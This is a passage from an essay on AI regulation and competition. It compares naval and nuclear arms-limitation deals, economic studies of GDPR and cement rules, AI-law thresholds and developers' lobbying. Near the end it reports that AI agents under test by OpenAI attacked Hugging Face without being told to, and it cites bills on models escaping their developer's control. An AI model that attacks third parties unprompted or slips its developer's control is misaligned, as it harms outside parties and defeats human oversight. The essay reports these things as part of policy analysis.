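| Britain | 583,375 | 604,450 | 49% |
| Japan | 448,928 | 299,700 | 60% |

The United States offered to scrap the most, both in tons and as a share of its fleet. About three quarters of that tonnage was in 15 unfinished ships, on which it had already spent some $330 million. This was a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than the table suggests if Congress would have refused to pay to finish the ships.

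Britain had been the leading naval power for more than a century and now had to accept equality with the United States. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, judges that Hughes's ratio gave Britain the worst deal of the three powers. But Britain was deep in debt, and it was better off agreeing to equality than finishing second in an expensive naval race.

Japan's naval planners wanted at least 70% of American strength, and the Americans insisted on 60%. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the lower figure in return for a concession, as The National Interest recounts. Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to attack Japan. Japan's alternative was an arms race against a much richer country, and according to The National WWII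 Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō saw that limits could work in Japan's favour because they would also shrink the American fleet.

The American negotiators also knew from decoded Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to. Japan did win one change to Hughes's list of ships to scrap. It kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship, and in return the Americans finished two more ships and the British built two.

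The treaty had no inspectors, but it specified how each country had to destroy its ships, and large warships were hard to hide. The powers scrapped the ships and then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty in 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships. Japan's naval leaders increasingly resented their lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. The limits expired two years later.

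### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, told a United Nations commission that it would give them up on certain conditions. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect everything else. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment to protect itself.

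The order of the steps favoured the United States. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls and penalties were working. Before then, the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and reveal its uranium deposits. If the plan collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have exposed its industry and military secrets for nothing. Under any treaty, the United States would also keep its experience of building a bomb.

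Baruch argued that a country needs more than words to reassure it before it gives up a winning weapon. That was a fair point, because the Soviet Union was secretly working on its own bomb. If the United States had destroyed its weapons first, it would have had no way to know whether the Soviets had stopped.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months of the agreement taking effect, and arrange controls afterward. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to give up its entire arsenal before controls were in place. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

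Each government could describe its proposal as a way to protect humanity, and each asked the other to take the first serious risk. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the American plan, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

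A different order might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The American offer was also less generous than it looked, because many scientists expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb within about five years, which would end the American monopoly anyway.

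### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries without nuclear weapons faced a more lopsided bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its nuclear materials. The five promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and doesn't require them to destroy any weapons.

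India objected that this placed the burden on countries that had no nuclear weapons. It had helped secure a United Nations resolution in 1965 calling for a balance of obligations between countries with weapons and those without, and it argued that the treaty did not provide one. The treaty stopped new countries from acquiring weapons but let the existing powers build as many as they liked. It also let those powers keep carrying out nuclear explosions, which it forbade to other members even for peaceful purposes such as digging canals.

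India was right about the text of the treaty, and for two decades events supported its position. The world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It has since fallen by more than four fifths, mainly because of decisions by the United States and Russia and treaties between them.

India also had a security reason to object. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty would have left India permanently without nuclear weapons beside a hostile neighbour that could legally keep them. India never joined. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, and in 1998 it tested weapons openly. Its complaint about fairness was sound, even though the complaint also protected India's option to build a bomb.

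Most governments joined, although many of them shared the complaint. For most countries, the danger was that a neighbour would acquire the bomb and force them to follow. The treaty bound countries without nuclear weapons equally, since each promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Some also had American or Soviet protection, which made the bomb less necessary. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, had campaigned for the idea at the United Nations since 1958, so it was not simply an invention of the nuclear powers.

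In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote. By then they had seen 25 years of unequal obligations, so they can't have thought it was a bargain between equals. The nuclear powers pressed hard for the extension, and many members valued new promises on disarmament. Their agreement shows that they preferred the treaty to its collapse, but not that they thought it fair.

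### What made a limit acceptable

Both proposals that became treaties left some countries permanently behind, so agreement did not require equal results. Japan accepted six ships for every ten American ones because it expected to do worse in an open race, while Germany in 1913 thought it could do better by continuing to build. How a rival expects to fare without a deal may matter more than whether the deal is equal.

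Visibly giving up ships still seems to have helped. Hughes named American ships before he asked anyone else to scrap theirs, and all three countries gave up roughly half of their tonnage or more. That made it harder to read his speech as a trick, even though Harding had political reasons for the conference. Britain would also have given up more ships than Germany under Churchill's offer, yet the offer failed, so a larger sacrifice by the leading state isn't enough.

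Verification likewise can help governments carry out a bargain only if they already want it. Governments could check the Washington limits by watching shipyards and scrapyards, and inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members some assurance about their neighbours. The proposed naval holiday would have been just as easy to check as the Washington treaty, but it was never agreed. AI chips and models would be harder to count than battleships.

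The order of the steps mattered most when one side had to give up something it could not get back. Under the Washington treaty, the powers scrapped their ships over the same period, so none had to disarm first. The Baruch Plan had no comparable exchange. The Soviet Union couldn't make its uranium deposits secret again after revealing them, and the United States couldn't quickly rebuild a destroyed arsenal. Smaller steps by both sides might have reduced the risk, although Stalin might have refused those too.

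Five proposals over 70 years can't establish a rule, especially when only two became treaties. The Washington conference followed a war that had left governments in debt and voters tired of armaments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly required countries to forgo a weapon they didn't have, and Best observes that governments have managed to ban everywhere only the weapons that the major powers could persuade themselves to do without. Battleships and bombs also brought in no revenue, so a country saved money when it stopped building them, but it would lose income if it slowed its AI industry.

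## What regulation has done to competition, and whom AI laws cover

Economists can often measure what a rule did to competitors even when nobody knows why its supporters wanted it. The most useful studies cover American rules on workplace safety and pollution, and the European Union's data-protection law. In most of them, small firms or newcomers lost ground, though some of the effects faded within months. AI laws are too new for such studies, so the best evidence about them is their wording.

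### Workplace safety and clean air

Bartel and Thomas (1987), in *Predation through Regulation*, studied the two American agencies that regulate workplace safety and pollution. They separated the direct cost of complying with a rule from its indirect effect, which is the advantage a firm gets when the same rule costs its competitors more. Large plants may spend less per unit on compliance, and inspectors may be stricter with some firms. Bartel and Thomas concluded that the rules burdened small firms more than large ones, and firms in the South and West more than those in the old industrial North. For some firms, the advantage could be worth more than the cost of complying.

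The word "predation" in their title implies intent, which wages and profits can't prove. Inspectors also tend to go where work is dangerous or dirty, and firms in those industries may earn more or less for reasons other than inspection.

The cement industry is a more detailed example. Cement is heavy and spoils in damp air, so producers sell most of it within 200 miles of the plant. The United States therefore has many regional markets, each with a few plants. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required existing plants to obtain operating permits and anyone building a new plant to go through an additional environmental certification. Industry sources estimated that the permit and the certification each cost roughly $5 million to $10 million.

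*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) used two decades of data on American cement plants. Fifteen firms entered regional markets before 1990 and four afterwards. Ryan modelled firms' decisions to enter, expand or leave, and estimated the costs that would explain them. The average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million, while the other costs hardly changed.

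He then simulated a typical regional market with two established firms and two that might enter. With the higher entry cost, the market had four active firms 40% less often, and cement cost about $1.50 a ton more. Buyers lost about $63 million over the simulation, in today's money, while the largest established firm gained about $33 million, or 6%. That gain is well above the price of the firm's own permit, so the rule would have left it richer. In a simulated market that started with no firms, those that entered earned less than they did with the lower entry cost, so only firms already in the market gained.

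These results depend heavily on the model. Ryan compared the years before and after 1990, and had no group of unaffected plants to show what would have happened without the law. His estimate of the rise in entry costs, about $41 million, is at least four times what the industry said certification cost, so something else may have discouraged new plants too. The largest firm's gain has a standard error of $19 million, so by the usual statistical test it could be zero. Ryan also left out the benefits of cleaner air, so the losses he estimates for buyers don't show whether the law was worthwhile overall.

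The cement case counts against inferring motives from profits. The industry's trade association fought the new emission limits in court, and Ryan thinks this litigation is partly why no firm had changed its production process by 2009. The industry did seek protection from competitors, but openly, by getting tariffs on Mexican cement.

### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect and use personal data. The European Union (EU) adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It is a better guide to AI than cement regulation because it regulates software companies whose products cross borders easily. It also applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so researchers struggle to find similar companies it doesn't cover for comparison.

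In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that websites hire to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 through a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites used 15% fewer vendors. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the enforcement date, so coincidence is unlikely.

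Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated by the measure Johnson and colleagues used. Google and Facebook gained the most. The websites' own choices seem to have caused this, since concentration rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent. A website may prefer a large vendor because it offers a better product or seems less likely to break the law.

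By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels for the market as a whole. In advertising, the category that regulators criticised most, websites still used 6% fewer vendors than before and the market was still 6% more concentrated. Despite the overall recovery, the law may still have been reducing vendor use, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and might have used even more by then without it. Alternatively, websites may have become less careful about complying when they saw little enforcement. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In January 2022 it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Google and Facebook, which had gained the most market share, were thus also among the law's main targets.

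In the second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR made about a third of the available apps disappear and cut the number of new apps by 47%. They found most apps through Google's suggestions, so many turned up in their data months after release. To avoid mistaking this delay for a fall in new apps, they compared only apps they had found within the same length of time after release.

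Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so losing a third of all apps need not have reduced competition by a third. The new apps that were never released may matter more. If nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, a law that halves the number of new apps will also halve the number of successful ones. Consistent with this, Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. They estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

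That estimate is probably the least secure of the GDPR results. New apps had become rarer before enforcement began, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the market was slowing anyway. Apple's store showed a similar fall, which rules out Google's own policies as the cause but not a worldwide slowdown. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey, which reached only developers still in business, supports a real effect but can't confirm the size of the estimates. This version of the paper had not been peer reviewed.

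Investors also reacted. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared the change in European deals after May 2018 with the change in American ones, a difference-in-differences design that removes any trend affecting both places equally. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States. European start-ups depend on money from abroad. Over the past decade, venture capital investment has averaged 0.2% of annual economic output in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

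Young companies suffered more than older ones. Deals for companies up to three years old fell by 30% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Foreign investors also withdrew more than local ones. Their deals fell by 22% and the average deal size by 42%, compared with 12% and 28% for investors from the start-up's own country. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors were better informed about how strictly their country would enforce the law.

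The comparison may exaggerate the loss. If an American investor passed over a start-up in Berlin and backed one in Boston instead, Europe lost a deal and the United States gained one, so the gap between them grew by two deals. Jia and colleagues found a similar drop relative to other countries, but some of the money could have moved there too. They also warn against applying their numbers to laws with different rules and enforcement.

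Their results suggest that a country that exports venture capital may keep more of it at home when another country adopts strict rules. Each government then has a reason to welcome strict rules abroad and choose lax ones at home, whatever it thinks about safety, even if all countries would be better off with strict rules.

At least one study, a 2021 paper by Zhuo and co-authors that Johnson and colleagues cite, found no effect on how the networks that make up the internet connect to one another. This is only weak reassurance, because the vendors that websites dropped account for little of the internet's traffic. But it does show that the harm from a broad law can be limited to particular markets.

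### Who has to comply with the AI laws

The GDPR and the cement rules applied to small companies as well as large ones, but AI laws usually apply only above a minimum size. The table compares the two American state laws with the EU AI Act's rules for general AI models with "systemic risk", its highest category. All three set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

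| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | No minimum |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Test models, including by simulated attack; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
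| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No, but a voluntary code calls for outside evaluation in many cases |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

None of these laws makes a developer wait for a government to approve its model. In August 2026 Sacks warned that an AI regulatory agency would create long queues of models awaiting tests, as Fortune reported. That may be a fair objection to a future licensing system.

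California's law exempts smaller companies from only some of its requirements. A company that has trained a model above the computing threshold and earns less than $500 million doesn't have to publish a safety framework, but it still has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise safety concerns. The law's fines apply only to the larger companies. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the full duties by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary.

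The California law doesn't require anyone to recall copies of a model that other people have downloaded, which is the requirement that would help closed developers most. It does count publishing a model's weights as a release, so an open-weight developer has to produce its report by the time it publishes them. Open and closed developers therefore have fairly similar duties, and the law doesn't eliminate open-weight competitors, even if Anthropic wanted one that would.

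The EU's rules may be harder on open-weight developers. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. The developer of a model that does must also keep assessing and reducing its risks, which is difficult once other people can alter copies of it. A start-up gets no exemption for having little revenue, though it can argue to the European Commission that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

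The ceiling on EU fines is also a larger share of revenue for small companies. For a company with revenue of €5 billion, the ceiling is 3% of revenue, or €150 million. For a company with revenue of €100 million, it is €15 million, or 15% of revenue. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so actual fines may be lower, but the ceiling may still worry investors in a small company.

American developers may have to satisfy several states at once. Illinois, like California, has enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. Another state's law adds little work if it lets a company reuse the documents it wrote for California, but much more if it defines incidents differently or requires separate reports.

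### The cost on either side of the threshold

The burden on a company depends on how many people it needs to do this work. Suppose the full Californian duties take 20 employees at $500,000 a year each, or $10 million in total, and the lighter duties take two, or $1 million. These figures are assumptions. For a large developer, the table uses Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion, which Fortune reported in August 2026, citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources.

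| Company | Annual revenue | Assumed cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $10 million | 0.015% |
| Frontier developer just above the threshold | $510 million | $10 million | 2.0% |
| Frontier developer just below it | $490 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Start-up that has trained no frontier model | $490 million | None | 0% |

The company just above the threshold pays a share of its revenue about 127 times as large as Anthropic's. If the full duties cost ten times as much as assumed, Anthropic would pay 0.15% of its revenue and the smaller company almost 20%. The exemption therefore protects start-ups well but leaves medium-sized frontier developers at a disadvantage, and they are more likely than new start-ups to become serious competitors. Google and Meta earn more than Anthropic, so the same cost would be an even smaller share of their revenue. This seems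 to contradict Sacks's claim that only Anthropic could easily comply.

The difference in extra cost could be larger than the table shows. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety policies before California required them, so they already paid for much of the work. A competitor without one has to do all of that work now. But most of this cost is fixed, and in the earlier example a fixed cost helped the surviving firms only if a competitor left the market. A cost of two per cent of revenue would rarely force out a company that wasn't already close to failing.

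The threshold could also make a company reluctant to grow. Suppose it keeps 20 cents of every additional dollar of revenue as profit. Growing from $490 million to $510 million would then add $4 million in profit, while the additional duties would cost $9 million. The company would be better off only once its revenue passed $535 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year would get from $490 million to $535 million in less than seven weeks, so it has little reason to hold back. A company that grows by 3% a year would need about three years, and it might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger one.

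Even so, computing power is a much bigger obstacle than paperwork. An Nvidia H100, a chip many developers have used since 2023, might perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that rate, reaching California's threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. The assumed $10 million for compliance is 7% of that, and the $1 million a smaller developer pays is less than 1%. By comparison, the cost of entry rose 22% in Ryan's cement study. A developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the safety documents, although it also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and data.

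### A fixed threshold in a growing industry

In August 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune. California's law fits that description today. It may no longer fit in five years, because computing gets cheaper and companies' revenue grows while the law's two thresholds, for computing and revenue, stay fixed.

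If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $140 million now will cost $35 million in five years. More companies will be able to train what California counts as a frontier model, even though it may be far behind the best by then. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a developer could reach it by spending about $14 million on computing now, or $3.5 million in five years.

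Developers behind the frontier can reach these thresholds quickly. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per fragment for each parameter in use, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for this model, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A developer that started there and quadrupled its computation every year would pass the EU's threshold in under ten months and California's in about two and a half years.

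At first, the laws didn't cover some of the cheapest competitors that American closed developers face, which is the opposite of what one would expect from laws designed to stop those competitors. As Chinese developers cross the thresholds, the effect on competition will depend on enforcement. California may have difficulty fining a company that has no office or property in the United States, whereas American developers can't easily avoid its courts.

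California's revenue condition slows the spread of the full duties to more companies. A start-up may pass 10²⁶ operations for little money and still have only the lighter duties until its revenue exceeds $500 million. The EU has no comparable condition, but the European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

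Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes an alternative: a threshold that moves with the industry. Regulators would judge developers partly by comparing them with the current leaders, much as bank regulators demand more of the largest banks. A model's score would be the computation used to train it, multiplied by how independently it can act and by how many people and systems it reaches. Independence and reach would be measured against the most extreme model in the industry. Small and open-source projects would mostly avoid heavy duties, and those duties wouldn't start to apply to a project just because computing became cheaper.

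A relative measure is better for competition but could be worse for safety. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous after a competitor releases a stronger one. A fixed threshold keeps the law applying to such a model, which is a reason to want one even if it gradually brings in smaller companies. Mehta's proposal partly addresses this problem by letting regulators tighten controls immediately when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability. Such tests would track the danger more closely than computing power does, but they would cost small developers money.

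### How duties reach exempt firms

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general AI model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that much computation would cost about $4.6 million at the prices above. Most businesses spend far less than that on adapting a model, but a well-funded start-up building on a published model could reach that amount.

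California's wording is less clear on this point. It counts the original training together with any later changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Read strictly, this could mean that a start-up that slightly adapts a very large open-weight model has made a frontier model of its own. If courts accepted that reading, the start-up would have to report on a model it did little to create, and companies might avoid large open-weight models. A narrower reading, which counts only the start-up's own work, would exclude nearly all such companies.

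Business customers could put a developer at a disadvantage even if the law exempts it. The websites that Johnson and colleagues studied dropped smaller vendors, apparently in part because large ones looked safer to deal with. A bank that buys an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with a published safety framework and a record of reporting incidents. Start-ups would then have to produce similar documents to win the contract, and the exemption would save them little.

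The comparison has limits, because European websites could be fined for a vendor's mistakes, while the Californian law places its main duties on the developer, not the customer. A bank therefore has less reason to drop a small AI supplier than a website had to drop a small advertising firm. Some customers may even prefer an open-weight model because they can run it on their own computers and keep control of their data.

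Investors may also respond differently to the threshold than they did to the GDPR. Jia and colleagues found the GDPR's largest effects among young companies raising their first money, which had to comply from the beginning. A new AI company in California can usually raise several rounds of funding before it has any such obligations. An investor who expects it to become a frontier developer will factor in the later cost of compliance, but at 2% of revenue, that is small next to the price of chips.

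## What AI developers have asked governments for

Several AI developers have asked governments for safety rules since 2023, and most of them have also worked to weaken or block some. The testimony, letters, draft bills and political donations of large developers are better evidence of what they wanted than the fact that existing AI laws mostly spare small companies.

### A pause and a licence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. About two weeks earlier he had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada. The company released its first chatbot, Grok, that November.

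Nobody paused, but a pause on those terms would have helped Musk. OpenAI would have had to stop, while xAI, which had no model yet, could have spent the six months hiring researchers and buying chips. In the leader-follower example, a follower gains from this kind of cap even if there is no danger. But Musk had been calling AI dangerous since 2014, and in August 2024 he backed a California safety bill that would have covered xAI too. His signature is therefore weak evidence of whether he was motivated by safety or by competition.

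On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency with the power to license AI models above a certain level of capability and to withdraw the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Stigler had warned about this kind of rule because an agency that can refuse a licence can keep a newcomer out. Two days later Altman wrote on Twitter that regulatory capture was bad and that regulators should leave models below the threshold alone.

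OpenAI had asked for something different in Europe. In September 2022, while European officials were working on the AI Act, it sent them a paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier language model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. *Time* published the paper in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament adopted that month did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate. OpenAI told *Time* that policymakers had asked for its views. Its position matches what Laufer and colleagues' model would predict for an upstream firm, which earns more when the duties fall on its customers.

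By May 2025 Altman had dropped his call for licences. He told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Cheap open-weight models had become a serious threat by then, so a company that wanted licences to keep rivals out had more reason to ask for them than in 2023. He may simply have adapted to an administration that disliked regulation.

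### Two California bills

In California, the companies had to take positions on actual legislation. Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure.

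| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before the final vote |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments |
| Meta | Opposed it as a threat to open models | Called it a positive step after it became law, but also funded a committee to support California candidates who favour light regulation |
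| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it; Chamber of Progress, a trade group it funds, opposed it |

Early versions of SB 1047 alarmed open-weight developers, who might have had to shut down copies of their models that they no longer controlled. Legislators then limited this duty to models under the developer's control. Anthropic moved towards supporting the bill after that change, which suggests that it was not trying to use the bill against open-weight competitors. The changes Anthropic asked for, such as dropping a new state agency and most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm, would also have made the law lighter for its competitors.

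Other large developers wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from these laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 that July. PYMNTS's *Senate Shoots Down 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations* described the vote as a defeat for large technology companies. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the large companies to keep seeking exemption from state regulation.

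### Political money

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and by the end of the year it said the total was $125 million. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025. The committee wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

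Former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Meta put $65 million into its own political effort and later took back $25 million, according to a reporter whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi.

Leading the Future and Meta account for about $165 million, roughly eight times Anthropic's donation. Public First hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total, so its opponents would have had more than twice as much even if it reached the top of that range. These figures mix pledges with payments, and much of Leading the Future's money came from investors rather than AI developers. But most of the known money was committed to opposing strict rules, which is evidence against the idea that the AI industry as a whole is frightening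 the public into demanding them.

This doesn't clear Anthropic, though. Sacks accuses it of seeking rules that hurt its rivals, and they would oppose both those rules and sensible ones that cost them money. Their lobbying therefore doesn't show which kind Anthropic wanted. OpenAI and Google's opposition to SB 1047 is somewhat more telling, since both could have met its requirements more easily than a smaller competitor. Apparently they didn't expect to gain enough from the harm to smaller rivals to cover their own costs.

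### The quarrel of August 2026

The accusation came up again after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Fortune reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei hadn't addressed it himself. Baker's account is second-hand and the company denies it, so it is poor evidence of intent.

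Amodei replied that how regulation affects competition depends on what it contains. He argued that AI concentrates economic power even without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. Open-weight models only partly solve this, since they need computing power too. He wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Sacks answered that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks himself thinks it is too powerful to centralise. Two people with no money at stake could have the same disagreement about the public interest.

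The Advanced AI Framework, a plan for federal law that Anthropic published in June, gives some support to Amodei's claim that his rules favour smaller competitors. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the plan would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion. An ordinary start-up falls below both thresholds, so the plan would not cover it.

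The spending test could still cover a newcomer with rich investors and hardly any customers, a company that would not face the full duties under California's law. Such a company might become one of Anthropic's most serious competitors. The test also has a good safety justification, because a developer can build a dangerous model before it sells anything.

### The call to slow down

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capability. He said this was needed because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked, without being instructed to, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

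Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Then, with government support, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman and Musk endorsed the general idea.

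Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A suspicious reader can take this to mean that the leading developers would stay ahead. It also describes the condition under which leaders in the race models accept a slowdown, so one would expect the sentence from a sincere chief executive as well as a cynical one.

President Trump asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. The companies probably didn't expect their proposals to ruin them, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real. DuPont also expected to survive the limits on CFCs, and CFCs did damage the ozone layer.

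### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. A bill is better evidence than an essay because it specifies the powers a company wants the government to have.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

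Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could stop a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model alone (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

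The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of the California law that Anthropic had supported. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk.

The main rival proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it would let a federal official license the evaluators and let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous development directly. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better on security, on models that escape their developer's control and on automated AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He expected unlicensed evaluators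 to compete to sell the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a post that thezvi reproduces. He said it didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. He said the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law, and the court procedure was meant to prevent abuse while allowing quick action in an emergency. He accepted that the wording on state laws needed revision. He also said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure a laboratory can shut down its models.

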